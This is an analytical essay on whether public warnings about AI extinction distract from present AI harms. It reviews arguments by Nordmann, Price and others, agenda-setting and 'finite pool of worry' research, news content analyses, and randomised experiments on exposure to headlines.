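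Nordmann returned to the subject in *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), written with Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science policy. The editors of a book on nanoethics had argued that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answered that this overlooks the questions that nobody examines in the meantime. Ethicists were discussing implants that might read thoughts, and mostly overlooking deep-brain stimulation, which already helped patients with Parkinson's disease and could also alter their moods and personalities. They also worried about the future power of medical diagnosis but paid little attention to the remote monitoring of patients, which was likely to change how patients dealt with doctors and hospitals.

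Nordmann and Rip granted that speculation is part of ethics, but they asked for less of it. They also asked for some scrutiny of the quality of promises, and for separate questions about each kind of nanotechnology. They had also noticed that the field's most visionary promoters were the first to call for ethical debate, because the debate made their promises more credible, an example of what is now called criti-hype.

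Nordmann and Rip's own figures, though, count against the idea that the supply of ethical attention is fixed. In 2003, three researchers in Toronto complained that there were too few serious publications on the ethics of nanotechnology. Six years later, Nordmann and Rip counted a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Thought-reading implants took attention away from deep-brain stimulation only if the people who wrote about the implants would otherwise have written about deep-brain stimulation. Some of them might not have written about nanotechnology at all.

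De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, proposes matching the kind of ethics to the maturity of the technology. Early on, she argues, ethicists should examine who is making promises about the technology, on what assumptions, and who will live with the results. As the effects become clearer, they can judge outcomes. De Jong applies the scheme to quantum computers. Extending it to AI would mean studying what chatbots do to their users and, for now, treating superintelligence mainly as a vision, to be examined for who put it forward and what they assume. But De Jong, citing Huw Price, adds that an unlikely scenario may deserve serious attention if its potential impact is vast.

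### How small a chance deserves attention

Price and Connelly used this principle against *Nature*'s editors in 2023. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) develops it using the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets' rubber seals had warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. The company's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of no more than 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

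Price takes the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. He thinks even that is generous, because a 1-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 lives, more than a hundred times the number who died in *Challenger*. With the 10 per cent chance that Hubinger gave, the expected loss is 800 million.

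Price puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to dismiss a danger to the whole species, because wrongly dismissing it would be the most harmful error of all. Emergency rooms similarly accept many false alarms about heart attacks to avoid missing a real one, whereas criminal courts give priority to not convicting the innocent. Nordmann had complained of exactly this reversal of the burden, and thought that whoever asks for attention should first produce evidence. The two disagree less than it seems, because Nordmann was writing mostly about promised benefits. A society that is slow to prepare for longer lives can catch up later, but it can't recover from extinction. Price therefore has the stronger argument about extinction, as long as the probability isn't negligible.

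That proviso matters because of the objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand attention for any fantasy by making the imagined disaster large enough. Price accepts that this is reasonable, but replies that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are very far from tiny. This answers *Nature*'s dismissal, but it makes the argument depend on experts' estimates, and Ball complained that nobody had asked where Hubinger's 10 per cent came from.

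Price's principle also has a limit: it sets the bar for taking a danger seriously, but not how many researchers a funder should put on it. That depends on how much difference one more researcher would make there, compared with one more on emotional dependence or false medical advice. Kapoor and Narayanan could fully accept the principle and still think that extinction gets too much attention. Price admits that time and money are finite, and recommends a single community that works on near and distant risks together.

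### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) complain in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that the distraction argument appears mostly in interviews and opinion pieces, and they try to put it in a form that philosophers can test. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, has an institutional stake in the answer because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

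1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment in AI;
   - technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy while calling for self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders aim their legislative proposals at possible future AI.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI causes today.

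If both premises are true, then talk of existential risk does distract people. For each of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They cite a nearly eightfold rise in funding for generative AI from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but find no evidence that the warnings caused it. Their simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the rush to build more such systems then caused the worry. This is their best objection, since ChatGPT came before the warnings of 2023. Still, ChatGPT could have started the boom and the warnings could have added to it.

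Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and campaigners signed the extinction statement as well as executives. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their products without relying on talk of doom, which is a good reason to think money and power explain the prominence of AI executives. But as Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge, those industries usually played down their dangers, so the comparison doesn't explain why the heads of AI companies have signed a statement about extinction.

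The evidence on how companies frame the debate is thin and comes mainly from two episodes in 2024. Google's chief executive called the biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, and whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. Google's apology after a public embarrassment reveals little about what the company emphasises when it lobbies. The OpenAI complaint suggests that the company wanted its staff to talk less about danger, but its leaders could still have chosen to talk about distant dangers themselves.

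For legislation, they rely on California and the White House. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. These cases show that politicians who hear about extinction can still deal with other problems, but not whether California would have passed more or stronger laws on present harms without the debate over the bill Newsom vetoed.

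Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because one side's gain in attention and resources is not always another's loss. They suggest that concern about extinction may even help, since many different dangers could contribute to it. Their only evidence is a December 2023 blog post by Erich Grunewald, which they also use to argue that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown. They concede that there may be some distraction. For instance, removing bias and toxic language from training data makes sense as a remedy for present harms, but someone worried about extinction might consider it useless.

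Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument with two premises and leave out the claim that attention is limited, which Richards and colleagues had made the centre of their case two years earlier. They cite that essay, but for a separate argument about humanity's chances to intervene before a superintelligence takes over. Without the claim about attention, the distraction argument has to infer neglected harms directly from corporate hype, and that inference clearly fails. The objections therefore weaken the claim that companies profit from talk of doom much more than the claim that legislators and editors can attend to only so many issues.

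### Substitutes or complements

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks AI could well kill everyone, goes further than Swoboda and colleagues. He thinks people should generally assume that claims of the form "worry about this distracts from worry about that" are false. In his view, explaining a new way AI is frightening doesn't usually make the old ways less frightening, and if anything makes them more so. He thinks critics treat the two worries as substitutes, like tea and coffee, when they are usually complements, like printers and ink.

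Mowshowitz allows for three exceptions: attention can be limited in politics, a fixed budget forces a choice, and opponents given five concerns may answer only the weakest. These exceptions cover much of the critics' complaint, which was mainly about legislators, funders and editors. Mowshowitz also alleges a kind of displacement in the other direction. He says that hostility to "AI ethics" has made even the word "safety" unwelcome to the Trump administration and many in Congress, so people worried about extinction struggle to get a hearing. If he is right, the two worries can hinder each other.

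Narayanan, one of the first people to argue that such fears are a distraction, has since said he was wrong about their effect on both public opinion and the groups that lobby over policy. He now thinks the AI safety community, which focuses on controlling advanced systems, and the AI ethics community, which focuses on fairness, accountability and present harms, have benefited from each other's work in many cases since 2023, despite their reluctance to cooperate. His first example was Biden's executive order.

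### Room on the agenda

Sociologists and communication researchers studied limited attention long before chatbots. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk described the media and other places of public debate as arenas with a finite "carrying capacity". Social problems compete for space in these arenas and need sustained drama to keep it. The arenas are linked, so a problem that gains attention in one tends to gain it in others. If this model is right, human extinction has an advantage over biased hiring software because it is more dramatic, regardless of which is more likely or more harmful.

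Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, turned the idea into a theory of the news agenda. An American network's evening news had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and *The New York Times* usually printed seven or eight on its front page. New channels and magazines could add space, but not hours to the audience's day. Even when survey researchers let people name as many important issues as they liked, people named four or five at most on average. Zhu concluded that the rise of one issue generally comes at the cost of another, and wrote the process as an equation:

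ΔP = b · Σ(M × Qᵢ) − c · Σ(Nᵢ × P)

Here P is the percentage of the public who call an issue the country's most important problem, and ΔP is the weekly change in P. M is the previous week's coverage of the issue, Qᵢ is the percentage concerned about a rival issue i that week, and Nᵢ is the coverage of that rival. The first sum represents people who shift their concern from rival issues to this one because of its coverage, and the second represents people who shift away because of the rivals' coverage. The constants b and c measure the strength of the two effects.

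Zhu tested the equation on the federal budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession, using 48 weeks of news from June 1990 to April 1991 and 16 opinion polls. As he expected, the deficit and the war each drew concerned people away from the other. But news about either one increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters kept speculating about what each would do to the economy. Zhu counted four of the six relationships as competitive, but two of those four were not statistically significant. The polls may also exaggerate competition, because a person who names the war as the most important problem cannot also name the deficit.

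The exception is the most useful result for the dispute about AI. By analogy, a report on extinction that also discusses false answers or manipulation could increase concern about those problems, as war reports increased concern about the recession, while a report that only describes a robot uprising might draw attention away from them. The content of the articles would then matter at least as much as their number.

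Later work has not settled whether issues usually compete for attention. *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022) studied the issues that concerned the American public from 1958 to 2020 and allowed for all three relationships. Competition prevailed, according to *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), from CCR, the research centre that Zhu directs. *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, by Jang and Park, found displacement within a single subject. In Twitter posts, blogs and online news from the four months after the South Korean ferry *Sewol* sank in 2014, attention to one target of blame displaced attention to another. The case of AI is closer to this than to a contest between separate issues, such as a war and a deficit, because extinction and present harms also compete for space within one story.

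Zhu also borrows Hilgartner and Bosk's distinction between concern about problems that directly affect a person and the "surplus compassion" left over for other people's problems. If surplus compassion shrinks first, talk of extinction should reduce concern about underpaid data labellers or wrongly rejected job applicants more than concern about harms to users. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI.

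### The finite pool of worry

Psychologists have a similar hypothesis about worry, called the "finite pool of worry", which goes back to the psychologist Elke Weber. According to this hypothesis, people who become more worried about one threat become less worried about others. For example, concern about climate change weakened after the 2008 recession. A rival theory, affect generalisation, predicts that worry about one threat spreads to related threats. *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern* compares the two theories for 31 European countries with equations that ecologists use for competing species.

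COVID-19 was an unusually good test because it arrived suddenly and had nothing to do with how worried people already were about the climate. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) asked 1,858 people in the United Kingdom the same questions in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. The fourth measure, how serious it was for themselves and their families, fell by an average of 0.1 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent chose COVID-19.

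What people posted changed much more. Tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent of British tweets to 0.064 per cent once the pandemic began. This share could have fallen without people tweeting less about the climate, but only if new tweets about other subjects had come to make up more than half of the total. Tweets containing the word "covid" made up 1.5 per cent. So unless other pandemic talk added a huge number of tweets, people were tweeting less about the climate. Distraction may not be the reason, since lockdowns also stopped some of the events that people would have tweeted about.

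In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues (2023) also found that as attention to COVID-19 rose in cities in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

Some results do suggest that worry is limited. *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’* (2022) followed a representative panel of 7,998 Norwegians from January 2020 to January 2021 and found a small but statistically significant fall in worry about the climate, mainly among people born before 1980. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* also cites falls in climate worry during armed conflicts. But in surveys from 28 European countries, people who feared COVID-19 more were also more worried about the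 climate, as affect generalisation predicts. If there is a limit to how much people can worry, they usually did not reach it even during the pandemic.

Readers may therefore stay just as worried about bias or privacy while newspapers print less about either. Extinction and bias are also both dangers of AI, so worry should spread between them more easily than between a virus and the weather. The Zurich experiments on headlines about AI are consistent with this, since readers became more concerned about catastrophe without becoming less concerned about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats that result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the question still open for institutional agendas, funding and regulation. Budgets and timetables limit what institutions can address, however worried people are.

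### Share, total and what would have happened otherwise

Suppose newspapers print 1,000 articles about AI in the year before a wave of warnings and 6,000 in the year after (these figures are invented). If the share about present harms falls from 40 to 30 per cent, the number of articles about them still rises from 400 to 1,800.

Whether the warnings displaced anything depends on what newspapers would have printed without them. The table gives three invented scenarios. In each, 40 per cent of articles would still have been about present harms.

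| Articles about AI without the warnings | Of these, on present harms | Actually printed on present harms | Effect of the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 2,400 | 1,800 | 600 displaced |
| 4,500 | 1,800 | 1,800 | None |
| 3,000 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 600 added |

In the top row, public interest in chatbots would have produced the same amount of coverage without the warnings, and stories about extinction displaced some of the other stories. In the middle row, the warnings led newspapers to publish 1,500 extra articles, and other coverage didn't change. In the bottom row, the warnings increased coverage of AI overall, including coverage of its present harms. The published articles alone can't show which case is true, because the figures are the same in all three.

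Critics can treat the falling share as proof only if they assume the top row of the table is true, and defenders can treat the rising total as disproof only if they assume it is false. Even a falling total would not settle the question, because a war or an election could have pushed all AI news off the front page.

Researchers can't observe how much attention present harms would have received in 2023 without the pause letter, so they have to estimate it. For individuals, they can run experiments that show warnings to some people at random and not to others. For newspapers and legislatures, they need something like Zhu's method, or an event whose timing had little to do with the news about present harms. Coxon's resignation might be such an event. A researcher could use coverage from the preceding months to forecast how much newspapers would report on chatbots' harms to users in September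 2026, then compare the forecast with what they printed after 8 September. The estimate would still be rough, because that summer's break-outs were already in the news.

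## What the news said before and after ChatGPT

If talk of extinction pushes other dangers out of the news, the effect should be visible in news archives. Researchers look for such effects using content analysis. They choose a set of texts, sort the contents into categories by fixed rules, and count the items in each category. They call the sorting "coding", whether people or programs do it.

Much of this work is about frames, a word with two meanings. In media research, a frame is the angle a journalist takes, such as AI as a threat to jobs or AI as a doctor's assistant. In linguistics, it is the situation a word calls to mind, including the roles in it. The verb "warn", for example, calls to mind a speaker and a topic. In a sentence about artists who warn against AI-generated images, the artists are the speaker and the images are the topic. Programs can find linguistic frames in tens of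 thousands of sentences, but finding a journalist's angle takes a reader's judgement, though some researchers now use a language model for this.

Journalists were writing about the dangers of AI well before ChatGPT. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, cites Fast and Horvitz's analysis of 30 years of *The New York Times*, which found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for better health care. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) cites Nguyen, who found explicit mentions of risk in 47 per cent of articles centred on AI, in a mostly American sample from before ChatGPT. Nguyen's four categories of risk were cybercrime and cyberwar, false information, surveillance and biased data, so the figure does not measure how often articles mentioned extinction.

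### Six months either side of the release

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. They took a ranking of the most visited English-language news sites and dropped those that require a subscription, such as *The New York Times*. That left eight American, five British and five Indian sites, including CNN, the BBC, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. From these they collected 5,846 articles that mention AI, dated 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, and extracted the 49,120 sentences containing the term. They then used a program to label the linguistic frames in each sentence.

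The sites published an average of 132 articles a month before the release and 842 a month after it. The rise is a little more than sixfold, although the abstract gives it as tenfold. Some sites had barely covered the subject before. Only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles in the sample date from the first six months.

Ryazanov and colleagues measured talk of danger by looking for frames about risk, warnings, weapons, crime and deception. At least one of these frames appeared in 37.7 per cent of articles before ChatGPT's release and 44.8 per cent after it. The total number of articles also rose sharply, so the count of articles with such frames went from roughly 300 in the six months before the release to 2,260 in the six months after. The warnings frame grew fastest, tripling its share of all frames.

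A word for danger doesn't show where the danger comes from, since a report on software that catches fraudsters also contains the word "fraud". Two coders therefore read 400 of the sentences with a danger frame, 200 from before the release and 200 from after. They marked whether AI was the source of the danger, a protection against it, or neither. The table gives their results as percentages of these sentences, not of all news about AI. The last two rows are calculated by subtraction.

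| What the sentence is about | First coder, before | First coder, after | Second coder, before | Second coder, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a source of danger | 35 | 64 | 31 | 67.5 |
| – a vague or unspecified threat | 13 | 28 | 16 | 30.5 |
| – something more definite | 22 | 36 | 15 | 37 |
| AI as helpful, neutral or balanced | 65 | 36 | 69 | 32.5 |

The critics can point out that the share of sentences expressing vague alarm roughly doubled. Their opponents can reply that the share describing definite dangers rose about as much by the first coder's count, and considerably more by the second's. Many of the sentences about definite dangers concerned fraud and abuse, from email scams to cheating in exams, and some of the later articles reported that chatbots had harmed their users' mental health. The share of sentences in which AI was harmless or useful fell.

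On balance, the figures count against the idea that vague warnings crowded out definite dangers on these sites in these months. Critics usually argue from a falling share for present harms, but here the share for definite dangers rose. It might have risen further without the vague warnings, though nothing in the sample suggests so.

The coders used the "vague threat" category for sentences that mention the risks of AI without naming any, so the writers may have had extinction in mind or nothing in particular. A term closer to the science-fiction theme is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what people can do. Ryazanov and colleagues found it in 15 articles before ChatGPT's release and 100 after, about 1.9 per cent both times. The term is only a rough guide to coverage of extinction fears, because a journalist can report a warning of extinction without using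 it. The sample also ends the day after the extinction statement appeared, so it contains almost none of the coverage that followed.

One result supports the critics' complaint that a few powerful people dominate the discussion. Words for people in charge, such as chief executives and heads of government, rose from 0.6 to 1.1 per cent of all frames, and sentences reporting what someone said also became more common. But Ryazanov and colleagues didn't check who made the statements, and a story about a minister who wants to regulate chatbots raises the share of words for people in charge as much as a story about Sam Altman.

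### British headlines

Headlines were more alarming. *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’* (Roe and Perkins, 2023) sorted 671 British headlines about AI and chatbots from January to May 2023 into categories drawn from the headlines themselves. The largest category was "impending danger", with 248 headlines, or 37 per cent. Another 26 per cent explained what AI is or announced a new product, 13 per cent described something useful it could do, and 11 per cent described its failures or misuse. The rest were jokes, journalists' own experiments with chatbots, and headlines that fitted no category.

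Headlines about coming danger thus outnumbered those about failures and misuse by more than three to one. The examples weaken this as evidence for the critics, because the larger category includes "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk" as well as a headline in which Elon Musk warns of "annihilation". Kapoor and Narayanan considered the effect on work one of the main risks of AI, so part of the 37 per cent is about a subject the critics wanted in the news. The smaller category is closer to present harms, and includes the case of a mayor who threatened to sue because ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery.

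Roe and Perkins have no headlines from before ChatGPT, so they can't show that the alarm was new. But their monthly totals show that headlines rose from 38 in January to 133 in February, held steady in March, and reached 195 in May. The steepest rise came weeks before the pause letter, so the letter didn't start it, though it may have kept attention high. The most likely cause was the chatbots themselves.

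### Swedish opinion pages

Bruinsma and colleagues searched Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023, found 318 opinion pieces that mentioned AI, and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three academics, from economics, computer science and political science, divided these pieces among themselves. They coded a piece as short-term risk if its central argument concerned a concrete problem "here and now", and as long-term risk if it concerned a hypothetical scenario or a threat to humanity's existence.

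Bruinsma and colleagues found 31 pieces on short-term risk, 11 on long-term risk and 32 with no central argument about risk. From January 2023, the number of pieces on short-term risk grew much faster than the number on long-term risk, but the paper shows this only in a chart of running totals, without separate counts for the periods before and after ChatGPT's release. With only 74 pieces, one writer can also affect the results, and the same mathematician wrote four of the 11 pieces on long-term risk.

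The computer scientists in the sample wrote 13 pieces on short-term risk and none on long-term risk. Politicians and campaigning organisations also wrote none on long-term risk. This is some evidence that the people who make or influence Swedish law were not preoccupied with human extinction, though what politicians write for newspapers may not reflect what they do in parliament.

Two of the pieces appeared in *Göteborgs-Posten* in February 2023, before the pause letter. On 18 February a writer accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later the paper printed an article titled, in translation, "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Moa Johansson, one of Bruinsma's co-authors, co-wrote the second piece, so another member of the team coded it. Even if that piece was not a direct reply, its title shows how warnings can add to coverage of present harms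 by giving other people something to argue against.

### News from 27 countries

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) worked on a far larger scale in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They gathered 42,853 English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to list every negative effect of AI that each article reported. GPT-4o found such effects in 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the effects by hand, and GPT-4o then sorted the rest by the same definitions.

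| Category | What it includes | Share of the 16,312 articles, % |
|---|---|---|
| Societal risks | Lost jobs, financial instability, deception, manipulated elections | 50.6 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | Privacy, discrimination, copyright, crime | 32.9 |
| Cognitive risks | Over-reliance, emotional harm, loss of human contact | 14.2 |
| Content safety risks | Abusive or sexual material, dangerous instructions | 8.3 |
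| Existential risks | Extinction, loss of control, systems that act against human interests | 7.2 |
| Environmental risks | Energy, water, mining | 1.9 |

Among articles that mention a negative effect, existential risk appears in 6.7 per cent in North America and 9.0 per cent in Europe. Societal risk appears in 50.9 per cent of the North American articles. An article can count in several rows. Existential risk appears in less than 3 per cent of all the articles the team collected.

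Allaham and colleagues conclude that the news media care more about tangible present risks than about superintelligence. The part about present risks is too strong, because the "societal" category includes jobs that AI might replace one day and a financial system that might become too complicated for anyone to control. GPT-4o's coding was also only moderately accurate. It scored 0.60 on a measure for which 1 means perfect agreement with the human coders, and it put about 15 per cent of the test cases in a plainly wrong category. Such errors matter most for small categories. If GPT-4o wrongly added one in 50 of the other articles to the existential category, the true share would be nearer 5 per cent than 7. Even so, no plausible error would make extinction the main subject of this coverage.

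The row for cognitive risks is the closest to harms to users, and Allaham and colleagues were surprised that it was so small. Extinction, the supposed distraction, got half as much coverage. If any subject crowded out emotional dependence and over-reliance, it was more likely jobs, elections or privacy, which journalists wrote about much more. The study can't confirm even that, because it combines all 34 months and doesn't show how coverage changed over time.

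*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) applied a different set of categories to 12,385 articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, over the same 34 months. GPT-4o did much better with these categories, scoring 0.90. The category covering over-reliance, unsafe use and loss of human agency was the least common, appearing in 9.3 per cent of articles. Its share was highest in British outlets, at 10.8 per cent.

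This second scheme has no category for existential risk. It groups extinction with reports of chatbots that work badly, under failures and limitations of AI systems, a category that accounts for 20 per cent of the American articles. Within that category, right-leaning American outlets focused on machines that might wipe out humanity, and left-leaning ones on weak safeguards.

Bias shows the same problem more clearly. Discrimination and toxic content appear in 36.1 per cent of articles from right-leaning American outlets and 24.9 per cent from left-leaning ones. The higher figure does not mean that the right worries more about AI discriminating against minorities, because many of the right-leaning articles complained of bias against conservatives, or of Google's Gemini depicting the American founding fathers as people of colour. The left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned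 down applicants of colour and a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a false facial-recognition match.

### Why the counts differ

The category that comes closest to covering extinction makes up between 7 and 37 per cent of the material, depending on the study. Most of this disagreement disappears when the studies are compared.

| Study | Material | Months | Category nearest to extinction | Its share |
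|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryazanov and colleagues | Danger sentences from 18 free news sites | December 2022 to May 2023 | Vague threats | 28 or 30.5% |
| Roe and Perkins | British headlines | January to May 2023 | Impending danger, including lost jobs | 37% |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Swedish opinion pieces | 2000 to October 2023 | Hypothetical or existential risk | 15% |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | Articles that report a negative effect | January 2022 to October 2024 | Existential risk | 7.2% |
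| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | Articles that report a negative effect | January 2022 to October 2024 | Failures of AI systems, including extinction | 20% in the US |

The broader the category, the higher the figure tends to be. Only the 27-country study isolates existential risk in news reports, and it has the lowest share. Headlines also exaggerate because editors write them to attract readers, and an article under a frightening headline may discuss several other problems. The figures also depend on the months studied. Roe and Perkins covered the spring when the pause letter appeared and Hinton left Google, while the 27-country study covers almost three years, including that spring and eleven months before ChatGPT existed. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) proposes that researchers group the frames they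 find under four common headings: conceptualisation, newness, user experience and evaluation. That would make studies easier to compare, but it wouldn't settle whether job losses and annihilation belong in the same category.

The large samples used by Ryazanov's team and Allaham's both left out most paywalled articles, and therefore much of what legislators and other editors are likely to read. João Magalhães and Rik Smit did read *The New York Times*, along with *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil, from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that all three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or to the climate, but that the recurring theme was that AI would inevitably change everything, though nobody knew how. Magalhães thinks this served the big technology companies, and that journalists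 should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology. If he is right, even coverage that didn't mention extinction helped the industry.

Counts like these can show each subject's total and share of coverage, but not why either changed. Xian and colleagues, whose work Bruinsma's team also summarise, found that news about generative AI came in bursts around technical breakthroughs and policy debates. A single event of that kind can prompt articles about both extinction and privacy. A count also gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item that hardly anyone opened, and it can't show what readers took from either. That would need experiments.

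### Machines that "think" and "say"

Gebru, Bender and their co-authors complained in 2023 that describing AI as if it had a mind leads people to trust it too much. News editors did publish such language. The Columbia Journalism Review collected headlines including "Bing's A.I. Chat: 'I Want to Be Alive'" and one that called ChatGPT a "scarily intelligent robot".

Ryazanov and colleagues measured human-like language about AI by counting sentences in which AI fills the role of a thinker or a speaker. Such sentences fell from 3.22 per cent of all sentences about AI before ChatGPT's release to 2.33 per cent after it, while their number rose from 190 to 1,011. The earlier share had been raised by a fashion for articles about what AI "thinks" a celebrity will look like at 70, which began with the new image generators of summer 2022 and accounted for more than a fifth of the earlier sentences.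 After the release, phrases such as "AI said" and "we asked AI" took their place. People who read the news in general would have met human-like language about AI far more often than before, even though it had become slightly less common within news about AI.

The measure misses human names and pronouns for chatbots, and it depends heavily on who does the coding. When two coders judged how human-like the sentences were, they agreed on only 65 per cent of the earlier ones and 59.5 per cent of the later ones. The coder with a background in computer science tended to read terms such as "machine learning" as ordinary technical language, while the social scientist read them as implying that the machine had a mind.

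The use of human-like language to describe the technology is more certain than the harm it may do. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Inie and others, including Bender herself, which found that such descriptions don't necessarily make people trust a technology more.

### September 2026

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew so much coverage that the coverage itself soon became news, as in Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026). Media critics harshly criticized it. Prévost (2026), in *L'IA va tous nous tuer* ("AI is going to kill us all"), described a media panic that delighted the industry. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, thought the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

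Bode (2026) criticised the press most harshly. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, he accused it of spending weeks falsely telling the public that software had reached human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. He added that the hasty adoption of bad AI could well kill people on a large scale, but that the coverage wasn't about this. His charge is unfair as a description of every report. VandeHei and Allen's article for Axios was headlined "Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans", but its text explained that the insiders feared future systems rather than an imminent threat. A count of headlines would support Bode better than a count of full articles, much as it did in 2023.

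These are columnists' judgements, and columnists are more likely to remember articles that annoyed them than routine ones about privacy or schools. Their columns are also part of the coverage. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption means asking people to ignore data centres and AI weapons. Her article, published six days after Coxon resigned, discussed both of those subjects. A content analyst could reasonably count it under extinction, present harms, or both.

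The categories of 2023 have also become harder to apply. Bruinsma's coders could group hypothetical scenarios with threats to humanity's existence because the two nearly always went together then. But an article about the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 reports actual harm to a company and may also present the incident as a first sign of the loss of control that Coxon fears.

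## Experiments that show people warnings of catastrophe

Critics claim that talk of extinction makes people care less about bias, privacy or false answers. A randomised experiment is a good way to test this, because when people are assigned at random to read warnings or not, any later difference between the two groups must come from the warnings or from chance.

### The Zurich experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim in three studies with 10,800 people, none of whom took part more than once. They recruited 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024 (Study 1), 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May (Study 2), and another 4,800 Americans on 13 June (Study 3).

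Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks from AI. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the tone the same across topics, they had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times*. The immediate risks included job losses as well as bias and misinformation, so the category is slightly wider than present harms.

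Everyone then rated statements about all three subjects. In Study 1, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 used all three questions.

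In Study 3, people rated immediate risks well above existential ones, both for how capable AI is of causing them and for how likely they are. They rated the two about equally for impact, which is odd if they took the end of humanity literally. Perhaps they used the top of the ten-point scale for anything serious.

The table compares people who read the headlines about existential risk with people who read none.

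| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
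| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers conventionally want it below 0.05, but about one test in twenty falls below that limit by chance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data, so they could expect three or four results below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines influenced nobody. The adjusted p-values are higher to allow for this.

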